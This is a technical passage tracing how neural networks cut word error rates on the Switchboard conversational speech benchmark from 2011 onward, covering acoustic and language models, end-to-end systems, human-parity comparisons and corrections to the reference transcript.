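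Deep networks were not fast at first, because they use nearly all their weights on every frame, while a Gaussian system can skip most of its Gaussians. Hinton and colleagues cite a network that took 1.6 seconds to process each second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using faster processor instructions. The 2011 network's clearest advantage was that it needed much less training speech.

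Deep networks helped laboratories that lacked IBM's long experience with Gaussian systems. In 2015 Saon and colleagues wrote that deep networks had "levelled the playing field" and that several groups had easily reached word error rates of 12–14% with much simpler systems than IBM's from 2004.

### Stronger baselines on telephone speech

Other researchers soon tested networks against Gaussian systems with speaker adaptation. The most useful comparison is in the 2013 paper *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks*, by Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues. They used Kaldi, a free speech recognition toolkit, and released their scripts so that anyone with the recordings could repeat the work. Both systems trained on the 300 hours of Switchboard, with features adapted to each speaker using fMLLR and the same 8,859 tied triphone states. The network had six hidden layers of 2,048 units.

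The last column of the table gives the network's error rate after *sequence training*. Like MMI for Gaussians, this training favours the whole correct transcript over competing ones.

| Test calls | Gaussian mixtures, MMI | Network, frame by frame | Network, sequence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 test, Switchboard half | 18.6% | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| 2000 test, CallHome half | 33.0% | 25.7% | 24.1% |
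| 2001 test, Switchboard-1 | 18.9% | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| 2001 test, Switchboard-2 | 24.5% | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| 2001 test, mobile phones | 30.1% | 25.3% | 22.9% |

On Hub5'00-SWB, the frame-by-frame network made 24% fewer errors than the Gaussian system, the same reduction Microsoft found when it adapted both of its systems. On the other calls, the reduction ranged from 16% to 23%. The 22% reduction on CallHome, whose callers come from a separate collection, is further evidence that familiar voices did not explain the network's success.

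But the 24% figure compares a Gaussian system trained on whole transcripts with a network trained on single frames. Veselý and colleagues also tested the Gaussian system before its MMI training, when its error rate was 21.2%. The network's relative advantage is 33% when neither system has transcript-level training (21.2% to 14.2%) and 32% when both do (18.6% to 12.6%). So speaker adaptation does not necessarily shrink the gap permanently. The 24% figure is still the right one for 2011, because Microsoft's network did not yet have transcript-level training.

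The Kaldi baseline was good for a system trained on 300 hours of speech, and it was better than Microsoft's adapted Gaussian system, which had a word error rate of 20.4%. It was still considerably worse than Cambridge's multi-pass system from 2002, which had a rate of 16.4%. The Kaldi network trained frame by frame made 13% fewer errors than Cambridge's system, and the sequence-trained network made 23% fewer.

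IBM had built some of the strongest Gaussian systems, so its results are a demanding test of neural networks. In *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models*, Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau (2012) report 16.4% on RT03S-FSH for their best Switchboard network, after sequence training. That is 12% lower than the error rate of Microsoft's 2,000-hour Gaussian system but still about three points above the estimate for IBM's own 2004 Gaussian system, so the network, trained on about a seventh as much speech, had probably not yet caught up with IBM's earlier work.

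### Why the gain was smaller on other tasks

The 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues collected results from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and the largest gain was on Switchboard. All the Gaussian baselines in its table used discriminative training.

| Task | Network's training speech | Baseline adapted to speakers | Gaussian mixtures | Network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, RT03S-FSH | 309 hours | No | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
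| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | No | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (sentence errors) | 24 hours | No | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | Yes | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | Yes | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

*Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (Sainath, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2013) gives the gain from deep networks as 10–30% across tasks. The Switchboard result is just above that range, and the results in the last two rows are just below it.

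The strength of the baseline fits the order of the gains in the table better than the amount of training speech or the room for improvement. The three largest gains are over Gaussian systems with no speaker adaptation, and the two smallest are over systems that had it. The amount of training speech does not explain the order, since YouTube had more than four times as much as Switchboard. The room for improvement does not explain it either. Hinton and colleagues point out that YouTube has no strong language model to narrow down the possible words, so a better acoustic model should matter a great deal there, but the gain was only 9%.

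In one series of broadcast news experiments, IBM added its standard techniques one by one to a Gaussian system, using either ordinary features or features from a deep network. With 50 hours of training speech and all the techniques added, the system using the network's features had a word error rate of 17.5%, the same as a system in which a deep network replaced the Gaussians.

| Techniques | 50 hours: ordinary | 50 hours: network | Reduction | 430 hours: ordinary | 430 hours: network | Reduction |
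|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-adapted features | 24.8% | 20.6% | 17% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 13% |
| + discriminatively trained features | 20.7% | 19.0% | 8% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 6% |
| + discriminatively trained Gaussians | 19.6% | 18.1% | 8% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 4% |
| + MLLR | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | 16.0% | 15.5% | 3% |

The network's advantage fell by half or more at the second step, when IBM added a method closely related to fMPE. This makes sense because fMPE does some of the same things a network does. Neither Microsoft's nor Kaldi's Gaussian baseline had it.

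The network's advantage would probably have been only modestly smaller against a baseline that used fMPE. On telephone speech, adding fMPE to an IBM system that already used MPE cut the error rate by a relative 7%. The same improvement would have lowered the error rate of Microsoft's Gaussian baseline on RT03S-FSH from 27.4% to about 25.5%, and the network's relative error reduction from 33% to about 28%.

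Differences between the networks probably account for some of the rest. Microsoft trained its seven layers of 2,048 units with about 20 passes through the Switchboard data. Google's YouTube model had 17,552 tied states, which made the output layer require so much computation that Google used only four hidden layers, three of them with 1,000 units. Its voice input network had wider layers, but Google trained it with little more than one supervised pass through 5,870 hours of speech. That network still made 23% fewer errors than a Gaussian system trained on far more speech, so with equal data the gap might have been closer to the one on Switchboard.

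## 2012 to 2017: the further reductions in error

Between 2011 and 2017 the best word error rate on Hub5'00-SWB fell from about 16% to 5.1%, a relative reduction of two thirds. The systems that achieved these results all scored frames with neural networks, but laboratories changed the networks, how they trained them, how much speech they trained them on, and the language models.

The 2013 result below is from the Kaldi network of Veselý and colleagues. IBM published four of the others in *Joint training of convolutional and non-convolutional neural networks* (Soltau, Saon and Sainath, 2014), the 2015 paper by Saon and colleagues, *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Microsoft's results are in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech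 Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017).

| Year | Laboratory | Word error rate | Training speech | Acoustic model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft | 16.1% | 309 hours | One deep network | N-gram |
| 2013 | Kaldi | 12.6% | 300 hours | One deep network | Trigram |
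| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 262 hours | One network, part convolutional | 4-gram |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 1,975 hours | One network merged from two | 4-gram, class-based, neural |
| April 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 1,975 hours | Three networks combined | The same kinds, larger vocabulary |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 2,000 hours | Many networks combined | N-gram, LSTM |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 1,975 hours | Three networks combined | 4-gram, class-based, LSTM, convolutional |
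| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 2,000 hours | Seven systems combined | N-gram, LSTM, one using the whole conversation |

(IBM's 262 hours are the same Switchboard-1 calls that others count as 300.) Microsoft presented its 5.8% as level with professional transcribers.

Some of the fall in error could have come from years of tuning to the calls in one small test set. IBM therefore also ran its 2017 system on NIST's 2003 and 2004 tests, which laboratories had mostly stopped using. Its error rates were 8.0% and 7.7%, about half the 16.1% and 15.2% that IBM's 2004 Gaussian system had scored on the same calls.

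### Training on whole utterances

The 2011 network learned to label one frame at a time, and its training counted every frame equally, whether or not a mistake there would have changed a word. Sequence training scores whole utterances instead. The most common objective is the MMI criterion from the Gaussian systems, which raises the probability of the correct transcript relative to competing transcripts. The acoustic scores now come from the network's outputs, divided by the priors and multiplied over the frames.

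The difference from frame training shows up in the error signal at the output for state $s$ in frame $t$. Let $\delta_t(s)$ be 1 for the labelled state and 0 for all others. The two signals are

$$\text{frame training: } \delta_t(s) - P(s \mid o_t) \qquad\quad \text{MMI: } \kappa\,\big(\delta_t(s) - \gamma_t(s)\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the constant that scales down the acoustic scores, and $\gamma_t(s)$ is the probability that the speaker is in state $s$ at frame $t$, given the whole utterance, the dictionary and the language model. Suppose a click on the line blurs a frame and the network gives the correct state a probability of 0.2. Frame training produces a correction of +0.8. If the rest of the utterance makes the word clear, $\gamma$ for the correct state is close to 1 and MMI training makes almost no correction. If a wrong word scores much higher, $\gamma$ for the correct state is close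 to 0 and the correction is large.

MMI counts only the exact transcript as correct, while minimum Bayes risk training maximises the expected accuracy of the output. The MPE criterion used in the Gaussian systems is one form of minimum Bayes risk training and measures accuracy in phones. Most laboratories trained networks with a version that counts correct states frame by frame. It raises the scores of states in transcripts with above-average accuracy and lowers the scores of the rest.

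The choice of criterion made little difference. The Kaldi network's error rate fell from 14.2% to 12.9% with MMI or MPE, and to 12.6% with the state-level criterion. In 2015, IBM measured the effect of the same kind of training on three networks trained on 2,000 hours of speech. The error rate fell from 11.7% to 10.3% for an ordinary deep network, from 12.6% to 10.4% for a convolutional one, and from 11.5% to 9.9% for a recurrent one, relative reductions of 12% to 17%.

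Some of that gain may not have come from scoring whole utterances. In a smaller experiment with 110 hours of speech, Veselý and colleagues realigned the labels with the network and repeated the frame training, which alone gave about half the improvement they got from MMI.

Sequence training also worked better when the network itself supplied the competing transcripts. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, a textbook chapter, describes a network with a word error rate of 16.2%. Sequence training lowered this to 15.8% with lattices of competing transcripts from a Gaussian system and to 14.1% with lattices from the network, presumably because the Gaussian lattices contained the mistakes of a different recogniser. Realigning and retraining the network before using it to generate the lattices lowered the rate to 13.5%.

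Producing the lattices required decoding the entire training set. In *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI*, Povey, Peddinti and colleagues (2016) eliminated both the lattices and the initial frame training. Their method computed the full sum over competitors on the GPU. A sum over all word sequences would have been too large, so they summed over phone sequences, using a 4-gram model that predicts each phone from the previous three. The network also produced an output every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10. The resulting graph for Switchboard had about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions, and summing over it took less than a fifth of the training time.

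With 300 hours of training speech, one network had a word error rate of 12.5% after frame training, 11.4% after conventional sequence training and 10.7% with lattice-free MMI. The lattice-free MMI version had about 40% fewer weights. The gain was smaller for a stronger recurrent network, whose error rate fell from 10.3% to 9.6%.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

In the 2011 network, every first-layer unit had its own weight for every input. A *convolutional* network treats the sound as a picture, with time along one side and frequency along the other, and slides small filters across it. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern learned at one frequency at slightly higher or lower frequencies too. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response among neighbouring positions, so small shifts in frequency, such as those between speakers with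 long and short vocal tracts, affect the output less.

On their own, early convolutional networks were no better than ordinary ones. Maas and colleagues got 15.8% error with a convolutional network and 16.5% with an ordinary one when both took plain frequency energies as input, but the ordinary network reached 14.9% with speaker-adapted features. IBM's two types scored 11.8% and 11.9%, but they made different mistakes, and averaging their output scores gave 10.5%. Soltau and colleagues then joined the two into one network with separate first layers and shared later ones, which needed less computing and set the 2014 record of 10.4%.

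Adding layers helped again, as it had in 2011. IBM's first convolutional networks had two convolutional layers with filters up to nine bands high and nine frames wide. In 2016 Saon and colleagues used ten layers of three-by-three filters, with about the same number of weights, and the error rate after training on Switchboard alone fell from 11.8% to 10.5%. Microsoft used a 49-layer *residual* network, in which shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. Each layer then only has to learn a correction, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Microsoft's network had 38 million weights, fewer than the 45 million of the 2011 network.

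Recurrent networks also came back into use. IBM's 2015 version fed values back in only one layer, over six steps, and took the same frames as input as the ordinary deep network it was compared with. Its error rate was 9.9%, against 10.3% for the ordinary network. The larger gain came from *long short-term memory* units, or LSTMs. Each unit has a memory cell, and learned gates control what enters it, how long it stays and when it affects the output, so the unit can keep information over many frames. A bidirectional LSTM network runs one set of units forward through the audio and another backward. With the same 2,000 hours and the same language model, IBM's four-layer LSTM had an error rate of 9.0% in 2016, 13% fewer errors than the ordinary network.

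IBM processed the audio in stretches of 20 frames. When a single-layer LSTM carried its memory over from one stretch to the next instead of resetting it, it predicted the states more accurately, but its word error rate rose from 10.5% to 10.9%. Saon and colleagues suspected that the longer memory conflicted with the constraints that the Markov chain and the language model impose on the sequence.

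Some of the progress had little to do with network design. In 2017 IBM added features from a second network, trained on complete utterances, so that its LSTM could use information from the whole utterance. The second network took plain frequency energies as input, which the LSTM had never received, and feeding them to the LSTM directly gave the same gain as adding the second network's features. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* lists the direct input as the largest improvement to the LSTM that year, from 7.7% to 7.2%.

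### Speaker vectors

From about 2013, laboratories also gave their networks a description of each speaker, called an *i-vector*. This is a list of typically 100 numbers that summarises how the speaker's audio differs from the average over all speakers. IBM appended it to the input at every frame. That does not suit a convolutional network, because its input is a grid of time and frequency and the i-vector's numbers have no position on it. Microsoft instead multiplied the vector by a learned matrix and added the result to the sums computed in each layer.

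Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, measured the effect on several networks trained on 2,000 hours. The last column adds Microsoft's own form of lattice-free MMI. Each cell gives the word error rate on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, then on the CallHome half.

| Network | Frame training | + speaker vectors | + lattice-free MMI |
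|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 13.4% / 21.9% | 11.5% / 20.1% | 10.2% / 17.9% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 10.3% / 17.3% | 9.9% / 17.6% | 8.9% / 16.3% |
| Convolutional, with a window that widens in higher layers | 10.4% / 16.9% | 9.3% / 16.4% | 8.5% / 15.2% |

On the Switchboard half, speaker vectors removed between 4% and 14% of the errors. On CallHome they removed at most 8% and made the LSTM slightly worse. Most of the Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, so the networks would have trained on similar vectors, and the Switchboard figures probably overstate how much speaker vectors help with a new voice. Lattice-free MMI gave gains of 7% to 11% on both halves.

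### Language models

N-gram models treat every word as an unrelated symbol. A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers learned in training. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so evidence about one also improves predictions about the others. A recurrent network can also base its prediction on everything said so far in the utterance. Neural language models were too slow for the main search, so the recogniser used an N-gram model to produce a few hundred likely transcripts, and the neural models rescored them.

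IBM reported the effect of each language model with the acoustic model held fixed. These are the rates on Hub5'00-SWB:

| Language model | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4-gram (4 million entries) | 9.3% | 8.6% | |
| Large 4-gram (36 or 37 million) | 8.8% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| + model M | 8.4% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| + neural models | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Better language models reduced the word error rate of IBM's 2015 system from 9.3% to 8.0% (14% relative) and that of its 2016 system from 8.6% to 6.6% (23% relative). Neural networks account for only part of these reductions. In 2015 they contributed 0.4 of the 1.3 points. Model M, a statistical model that groups words into classes, contributed another 0.4, and a larger 4-gram model contributed 0.5, of which 0.1 or 0.2 came from a wider search. The neural models of 2015 and 2016 were not recurrent. In 2017 IBM replaced them with four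 LSTMs and a convolutional model, and the neural contribution rose to 0.6 points.

Microsoft relied more heavily on recurrent language models. With its residual network as the acoustic model, it cut the error rate from 8.6% to 7.6% by adding a first recurrent language model trained on telephone transcripts. It then reached 6.6% with further changes, which included training on web text, using LSTM units and adding a second set of models that predicted each word from the words after it.

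In 2017 Microsoft also built a model that used everything both callers had said so far. Given correct transcripts of the earlier turns, its perplexity on the test calls (roughly, the number of equally likely words left at each point) was 35, compared with 45 for a model limited to the current utterance. In actual use, the earlier turns came from the recogniser and contained errors, and the perplexity was 38. The word error rate fell only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

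### Combining systems

Laboratories had combined the outputs of several Gaussian systems for years, and they did the same with networks. If the networks share a set of tied states, the simplest method is to average their scores at every frame. Otherwise, laboratories still used word-by-word voting. In 2016, IBM averaged three networks and got a word error rate of 8.6%, compared with 9.0% for its best single network. In 2017, the same method reduced IBM's error rate from 7.2% to 6.7%.

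Microsoft gained more from combining networks. In October 2016 its best single network had a word error rate of 6.6% and the full combination 5.8%, a relative reduction of 12%. Even combining similar networks helped. Four LSTMs that differed only in settings such as the number of tied states and the pronunciation dictionary scored 6.7% to 7.0% separately and 6.0% together.

Xiong and colleagues put the gain from combination in 2017 at only 4% over the best individual systems, but those systems were already averages of three or four networks. The single LSTMs in the final combination scored 6.3% each, so combination and the last rounds of rescoring together removed 19% of the errors. The last step was a penalty on words like "uh-huh", which the system tended to output when a speaker had only said "uh". This penalty lowered the error rate from 5.2% to 5.1%, a difference of about 20 words in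 the whole test.

### From 300 to 2,000 hours

The systems that set record low error rates from 2015 onward were trained on Fisher calls as well as Switchboard, which gave them nearly seven times as much speech as Switchboard alone. Several papers report results for the same design trained with and without the Fisher calls, which isolates the effect of the added speech on the acoustic model.

| Acoustic model | Hub5'00-SWB | CallHome half | RT03S-FSH |
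|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, ten convolutional layers | 10.5% to 9.4% (down 10%) | | |
| Microsoft, residual network | 7.7% to 6.6% (down 14%) | 17.0% to 12.5% (down 26%) | |
| Kaldi, time-delay network | 10.2% to 9.2% (down 10%) | 20.5% to 17.3% (down 16%) | 14.2% to 9.8% (down 31%) |
| Kaldi, bidirectional LSTM | 9.6% to 8.5% (down 11%) | 19.3% to 15.3% (down 21%) | 13.2% to 9.6% (down 27%) |

The extra speech reduced error on Hub5'00-SWB by roughly 10–15%. IBM's residual network had a larger reduction, 19%, though IBM made that comparison before sequence training. The benefit was two or three times as large on RT03S-FSH, which consists of Fisher calls. Hub5'00-SWB understates the benefit because its calls closely resemble the original 300 hours and mostly feature the same speakers.

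Extra training data did not always reduce error. When Maas and colleagues added the Fisher calls in 2014, the word error rate of their standard five-layer network fell from 27.1% to 24.7% on CallHome but rose from 15.1% to 16.2% on Hub5'00-SWB. Even a network with 400 million weights only brought the Hub5'00-SWB figure back to 15.0%. The comparison is not exact because their language model also changed, and the Fisher transcripts are less accurate than the Switchboard ones.

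The strongest Gaussian systems of 2004 would probably have had an error rate of 13% or 14% on RT03S-FSH. By 2016, a single LSTM network in the Kaldi results matched that estimate when trained on 300 hours, and the same network trained on 2,100 hours had an error rate of 9.6%.

### How much each part contributed

IBM's reduction from 10.4% in 2014 to 8.0% in 2015 is the easiest to attribute to specific changes, because both systems started from the same small language model. Seven times as much speech, a recurrent network and a larger set of tied states together lowered the rate to 9.3%. Better language models lowered it to 8.0%, accounting for 57% of the reduction on a logarithmic scale.

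Over the whole period the division is rougher. It is possible to go from the 2011 network to Microsoft's 2017 system in three steps:

| Step | Hub5'00-SWB | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2011 network to one LSTM network, trained on 2,000 hours, with an N-gram language model | 16.1% to 8.0% | 61% |
| Neural language models | 8.0% to 6.3% | 21% |
| Combination and final rescoring | 6.3% to 5.1% | 18% |

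The first step includes the extra training speech. If that speech cut errors by 10–15%, it accounts for 9–14% of the total reduction. The step also includes a larger N-gram model, which accounts for another 5–11% if it helped Microsoft as much as it helped IBM. That leaves about 40% for better acoustic networks, speaker vectors and sequence training, while language models of all kinds account for between a quarter and a third. These shares would change if the steps came in a different order, but in no plausible order would one ingredient account for most of the reduction.

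### What remained from the Gaussian systems

The record systems still depended on Gaussian mixtures. In 2015 IBM used a system of 300,000 Gaussians to assign a state to every training frame, and adapted the features to each speaker with VTLN and fMLLR. A decision tree still defined the tied states, although networks could use more of them. IBM tried 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 states and got the best result with 32,000. Saon and colleagues counted a strong Gaussian system among the ingredients of a good recogniser. Even lattice-free MMI needed a Gaussian system for the alignments and the tree.

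Most of these parts were becoming optional. Microsoft's networks took the energies in frequency bands as input, without VTLN or fMLLR, and had lower error rates than IBM's in 2016. Its residual network had an error rate of 6.9% when trained on alignments from Gaussian mixtures and 6.6% with alignments from a neural network. By 2017, IBM had switched to an LSTM for estimating its speaker transforms.

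### The first end-to-end systems

A few groups tried to remove the old structure altogether. The best known early attempt is *Deep Speech*, which the Chinese company Baidu published in December 2014. Its recurrent network converts audio to letters without a pronunciation dictionary, phones, tied states, a hidden Markov model, or a Gaussian system to label the frames.

Without frame labels, training has to allow for every possible timing of the letters. *Connectionist temporal classification*, or CTC, does this with an extra "blank" symbol. At each moment the network gives a probability to every letter, the space, the apostrophe and the blank. To read off the text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "cc-aat" and "-ca--t" both become "cat". The probability of a transcript $w$ is the sum over all symbol sequences $\pi$ that reduce to it:

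$$P(w \mid Y) = \sum_{\pi \to w}\; \prod_t P(\pi_t \mid Y)$$

CTC training maximises the log probability of the correct transcript. As Povey and colleagues point out, MMI does the same. CTC makes the probabilities add up to one at every frame, whereas MMI does so only over whole sequences. Some of the ideas in lattice-free MMI came from work on CTC.

Deep Speech still used a separate 4-gram language model to correct its neural network's output. The network often spelled words phonetically, such as "bostin" for "Boston".

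Deep Speech, when trained on 300 hours of speech, had a word error rate of 25.9% on the whole of Hub5'00. Kaldi's Gaussian system had 25.8%, and Kaldi's sequence-trained network had 18.4%. Adding the Fisher calls to the training data and averaging four networks reduced Deep Speech's rate to 16.0%, which Baidu described as the best published result on the full set. The claim was true only because IBM had not yet released its CallHome score. IBM's 2014 network had 10.4% on the Switchboard half and 19.1% on CallHome, or just under 15% overall, after training on about an eighth as much speech as Deep Speech.

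End-to-end networks had to learn from examples what other systems got from the dictionary and the decision tree, which probably explains why they needed so much more data. Povey and colleagues could not get CTC to beat ordinary frame training with only hundreds of hours of speech. In 2016 IBM still judged end-to-end systems inferior and built its record system the traditional way. That had changed by 2021, when Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury combined two end-to-end models with a strong language model and reached a word error rate of 5.0% on Hub5'00-SWB with the 300 hours of Switchboard alone (*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*). Deep Speech had reached about 20% on the same calls with the same training speech.

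## 2016 to 2026: human error rates and the limits of the test

By 2017 the best recognisers got about one word in twenty wrong on Hub5'00-SWB. Error rates that low are hard to interpret because people transcribing the same calls disagree about nearly as many words, and recognisers are scored against a transcript that people wrote. A lower error rate can come from better recognition or from a closer match to one transcriber's habits.

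### How often people get words wrong

For almost twenty years, the usual figure for human error on Switchboard was 4%, from a 1997 article by Richard Lippmann. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that Lippmann's only source was a "personal communication", without further data.

Better evidence came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which compared several transcripts of NIST's 2003 test calls and found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, and quick ones on 9.6%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) attributes 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers to judgement calls over contractions, stumbles and rapid or unclear speech. Most of the Fisher training data has only quick transcripts, so the 2,000-hour networks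 learned from text with more errors than their own output.

In 2016, Microsoft measured human error on Hub5'00 by adding the test calls to one week's recordings for a commercial transcription company it regularly used, without telling the company. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. Like the recogniser, they worked from short segments of one speaker at a time. Xiong and colleagues based the claim of human parity on the resulting error rates, which were 5.9% on the Switchboard half and 11.3% on CallHome for the transcribers, and 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

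IBM thought 5.9% looked high and ran its own test with the transcription company Appen. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth, more senior, checked each transcript. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* gives the results:

| Transcriber | Switchboard half, before and after checking | CallHome half, before and after checking |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 1 | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
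| IBM 2 | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM 3 | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's company | 5.9% after checking | 11.3% after checking |

As the human rate, IBM used 5.1%, the lowest of three transcribers' error rates on the test. Their average after checking was 5.3%, so this choice explains only 0.2 of the 0.8 points between the two companies' figures. The rest probably reflects extra care. IBM picked the transcribers for their past work and taught them the Linguistic Data Consortium's conventions. The transcribers also knew about the experiment, and their first pass alone took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording.

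The gap on CallHome is much larger. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better there because they could hear the whole conversation. IBM's paper attributes the gap to omitted words, and the two explanations are compatible. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

IBM's own system then had error rates of 5.5% on the Switchboard half and 10.3% on CallHome, so IBM considered parity within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. Microsoft's later journal article, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017), is also more cautious than the company's first report. It describes recognisers as "approximating human parity" if they have enough training data of the right kind.

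The human error rate depends on how the transcription is done, so a recogniser has no single figure to reach. Stolcke and Droppo note that adding transcribers, or letting them discuss their disagreements, would lower the rate further. Both companies' figures apply only to these calls, although *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) notes that people have sometimes mistaken them for a general human error rate.

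### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Stolcke and Droppo compared the errors in Microsoft's human and machine transcripts. Speakers who were hard for the recogniser also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.65 on the Switchboard half and 0.73 on CallHome. The recogniser and the transcribers both made most of their errors on short, common words such as "I", "it" and "and". The one clear difference was that the recogniser wrote "uh-huh" for "uh" 29 times on the Switchboard half, while the transcribers did so four times. People rarely confuse the two, presumably because "uh" signals that the speaker wants to keep talking and "uh-huh" invites the other person to go on.

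At a speech technology conference, they also showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors could not listen to the recordings. They chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

The comparison also helps check whether speaker overlap between the training and test data affected the results. The recogniser had a higher error rate on the four Switchboard speakers missing from its training data (7.5%, against 5.9% for the rest). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed nearly the same gap (7.7% against 6.0%). Those four speakers may simply be harder to understand, though they are too few to settle the question.

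Lists of the most frequent errors are a weak test of whether people and recognisers make similar errors, because the most common English words will appear on almost any such list. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, reanalysed the same transcripts and allowed for how often each kind of word occurs. Although the transcribers and the recogniser had similar error totals, the transcribers tended to leave words out, while the recogniser tended to replace them with wrong ones. The recogniser omitted 31% fewer words than the transcribers on the Switchboard half and 49% fewer on CallHome. The transcribers missed 8% of conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "well" on the Switchboard half and over 13% on CallHome.

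Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce Microsoft's error rates, probably because they prepared the text differently, for example by counting a contraction as one word. On the Switchboard half, they got 7.0% for the human transcribers and 6.9% for the machine. Their human rate was 1.1 points higher than Microsoft's, although the human transcripts were the same. That difference is larger than the 0.8 points separating Microsoft's human figure from IBM's.

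### The lowest published error rate

The lowest published word error rate on Hub5'00-SWB is 4.3%, from Tüske and colleagues at IBM in 2021. They combined four end-to-end networks trained on 2,000 hours of calls. Each network processes the audio and then produces the transcript one word fragment at a time, taking into account the fragments it has already produced. The best single network had an error rate of 4.5%.

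Other large efforts came close to the Switchboard record but did not beat it. *SpeechStew* (2021) describes one network, trained on a mixture of public speech collections, that scored 4.7% without a separate language model. In *BigSSL* (2021), Zhang, Park and colleagues pre-trained networks of up to 8 billion weights on about a million hours of YouTube audio. No laboratory appears to have published a lower score against the original reference transcript since.

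The record is lower than any human error rate measured on those calls, but Tüske and colleagues do not claim that their system transcribes speech better than people. They note that most of the speakers appear in the training data, that they tuned the system's settings on Hub5'00 itself, and that the human error rate may be an overestimate. Their results on other calls support this caution. On CallHome, the system's error rate was 6.8%, the same as that of IBM's best transcriber. On NIST's 2002 and 2004 tests, its rates were 6.3% and 5.2%, slightly worse than the human rates of 6.0% and 4.7% that they cite. On the 2003 test, the human rate was 4.5%, while the system's was 5.9% on the Fisher half (RT03S-FSH) and 7.2% on the other half.

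### Mistakes in the reference transcript

In 2022 the speech company Mod9 checked the reference transcript for the Switchboard half. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* reports that Mod9 hired a linguist to listen to the calls and correct the text, with four independent human transcripts for comparison. IBM supplied the output of its record-setting system, and Mod9 also ran several commercial recognisers and a free Kaldi system.

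The vast majority of the corrections were to contractions. A program included with NIST's test set had split every contraction in the reference into separate words, so "I'm" always became "I am". The linguist restored whichever form the speaker had used.

Mod9 also changed the scoring. It accepted either form of a contraction, stopped counting sounds such as "uh" and "uh-huh", and aligned each caller's side of the conversation as one stretch. The table gives the word error rate at four points in this process. The second column uses a later version of NIST's list of equivalent spellings.

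| System | Original files | Later spelling list | Corrected transcript | All scoring changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system | 4.63% | 4.39% | 2.72% | 2.30% |
| Microsoft Azure | 8.62% | 7.95% | 6.08% | 4.50% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 8.25% | 8.05% | 5.65% | 5.01% |
| Google Cloud | 11.10% | 10.86% | 8.65% | 6.42% |
| Kaldi | 10.18% | 9.92% | 8.15% | 6.43% |
| IBM Watson, older model | 12.37% | 12.20% | 10.42% | 9.67% |

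About half of the IBM research system's apparent errors disappeared, most of them when the transcript changed. Many of the transcript corrections undid the automatic splitting rather than fixing words the original transcribers had misheard. The scoring changes also made the test easier in places by leaving out sounds that recognisers often get wrong, and they moved Amazon from ahead of Microsoft to behind it in the ranking.

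Microsoft's was the only commercial system with a word error rate below 5% when given whole calls. Amazon's also fell below 5%, to 4.29%, when the audio was already cut into stretches of speech, as it usually is for research systems.

Mod9 also bought transcripts from human services. The two that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84% under the new scoring, about twice the rate of IBM's research system. Much of the difference came from words the transcribers left out. Among the words each transcript contained, 1.9% were wrong in IBM's output and 2.5% to 2.8% were wrong in the transcripts from four human services. By that measure IBM's system still did better than the human transcribers, but the best commercial recogniser, at 3.6%, did worse.

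### How reference errors shrink late gains

Correcting the reference transcript lowered every system's error rate by a similar amount, 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, although the rates had ranged from 4.4% to 12.2%. Errors in the transcript therefore add a roughly constant amount to every score, which matters little when a system gets a quarter of the words wrong but a lot when it gets a twentieth wrong.

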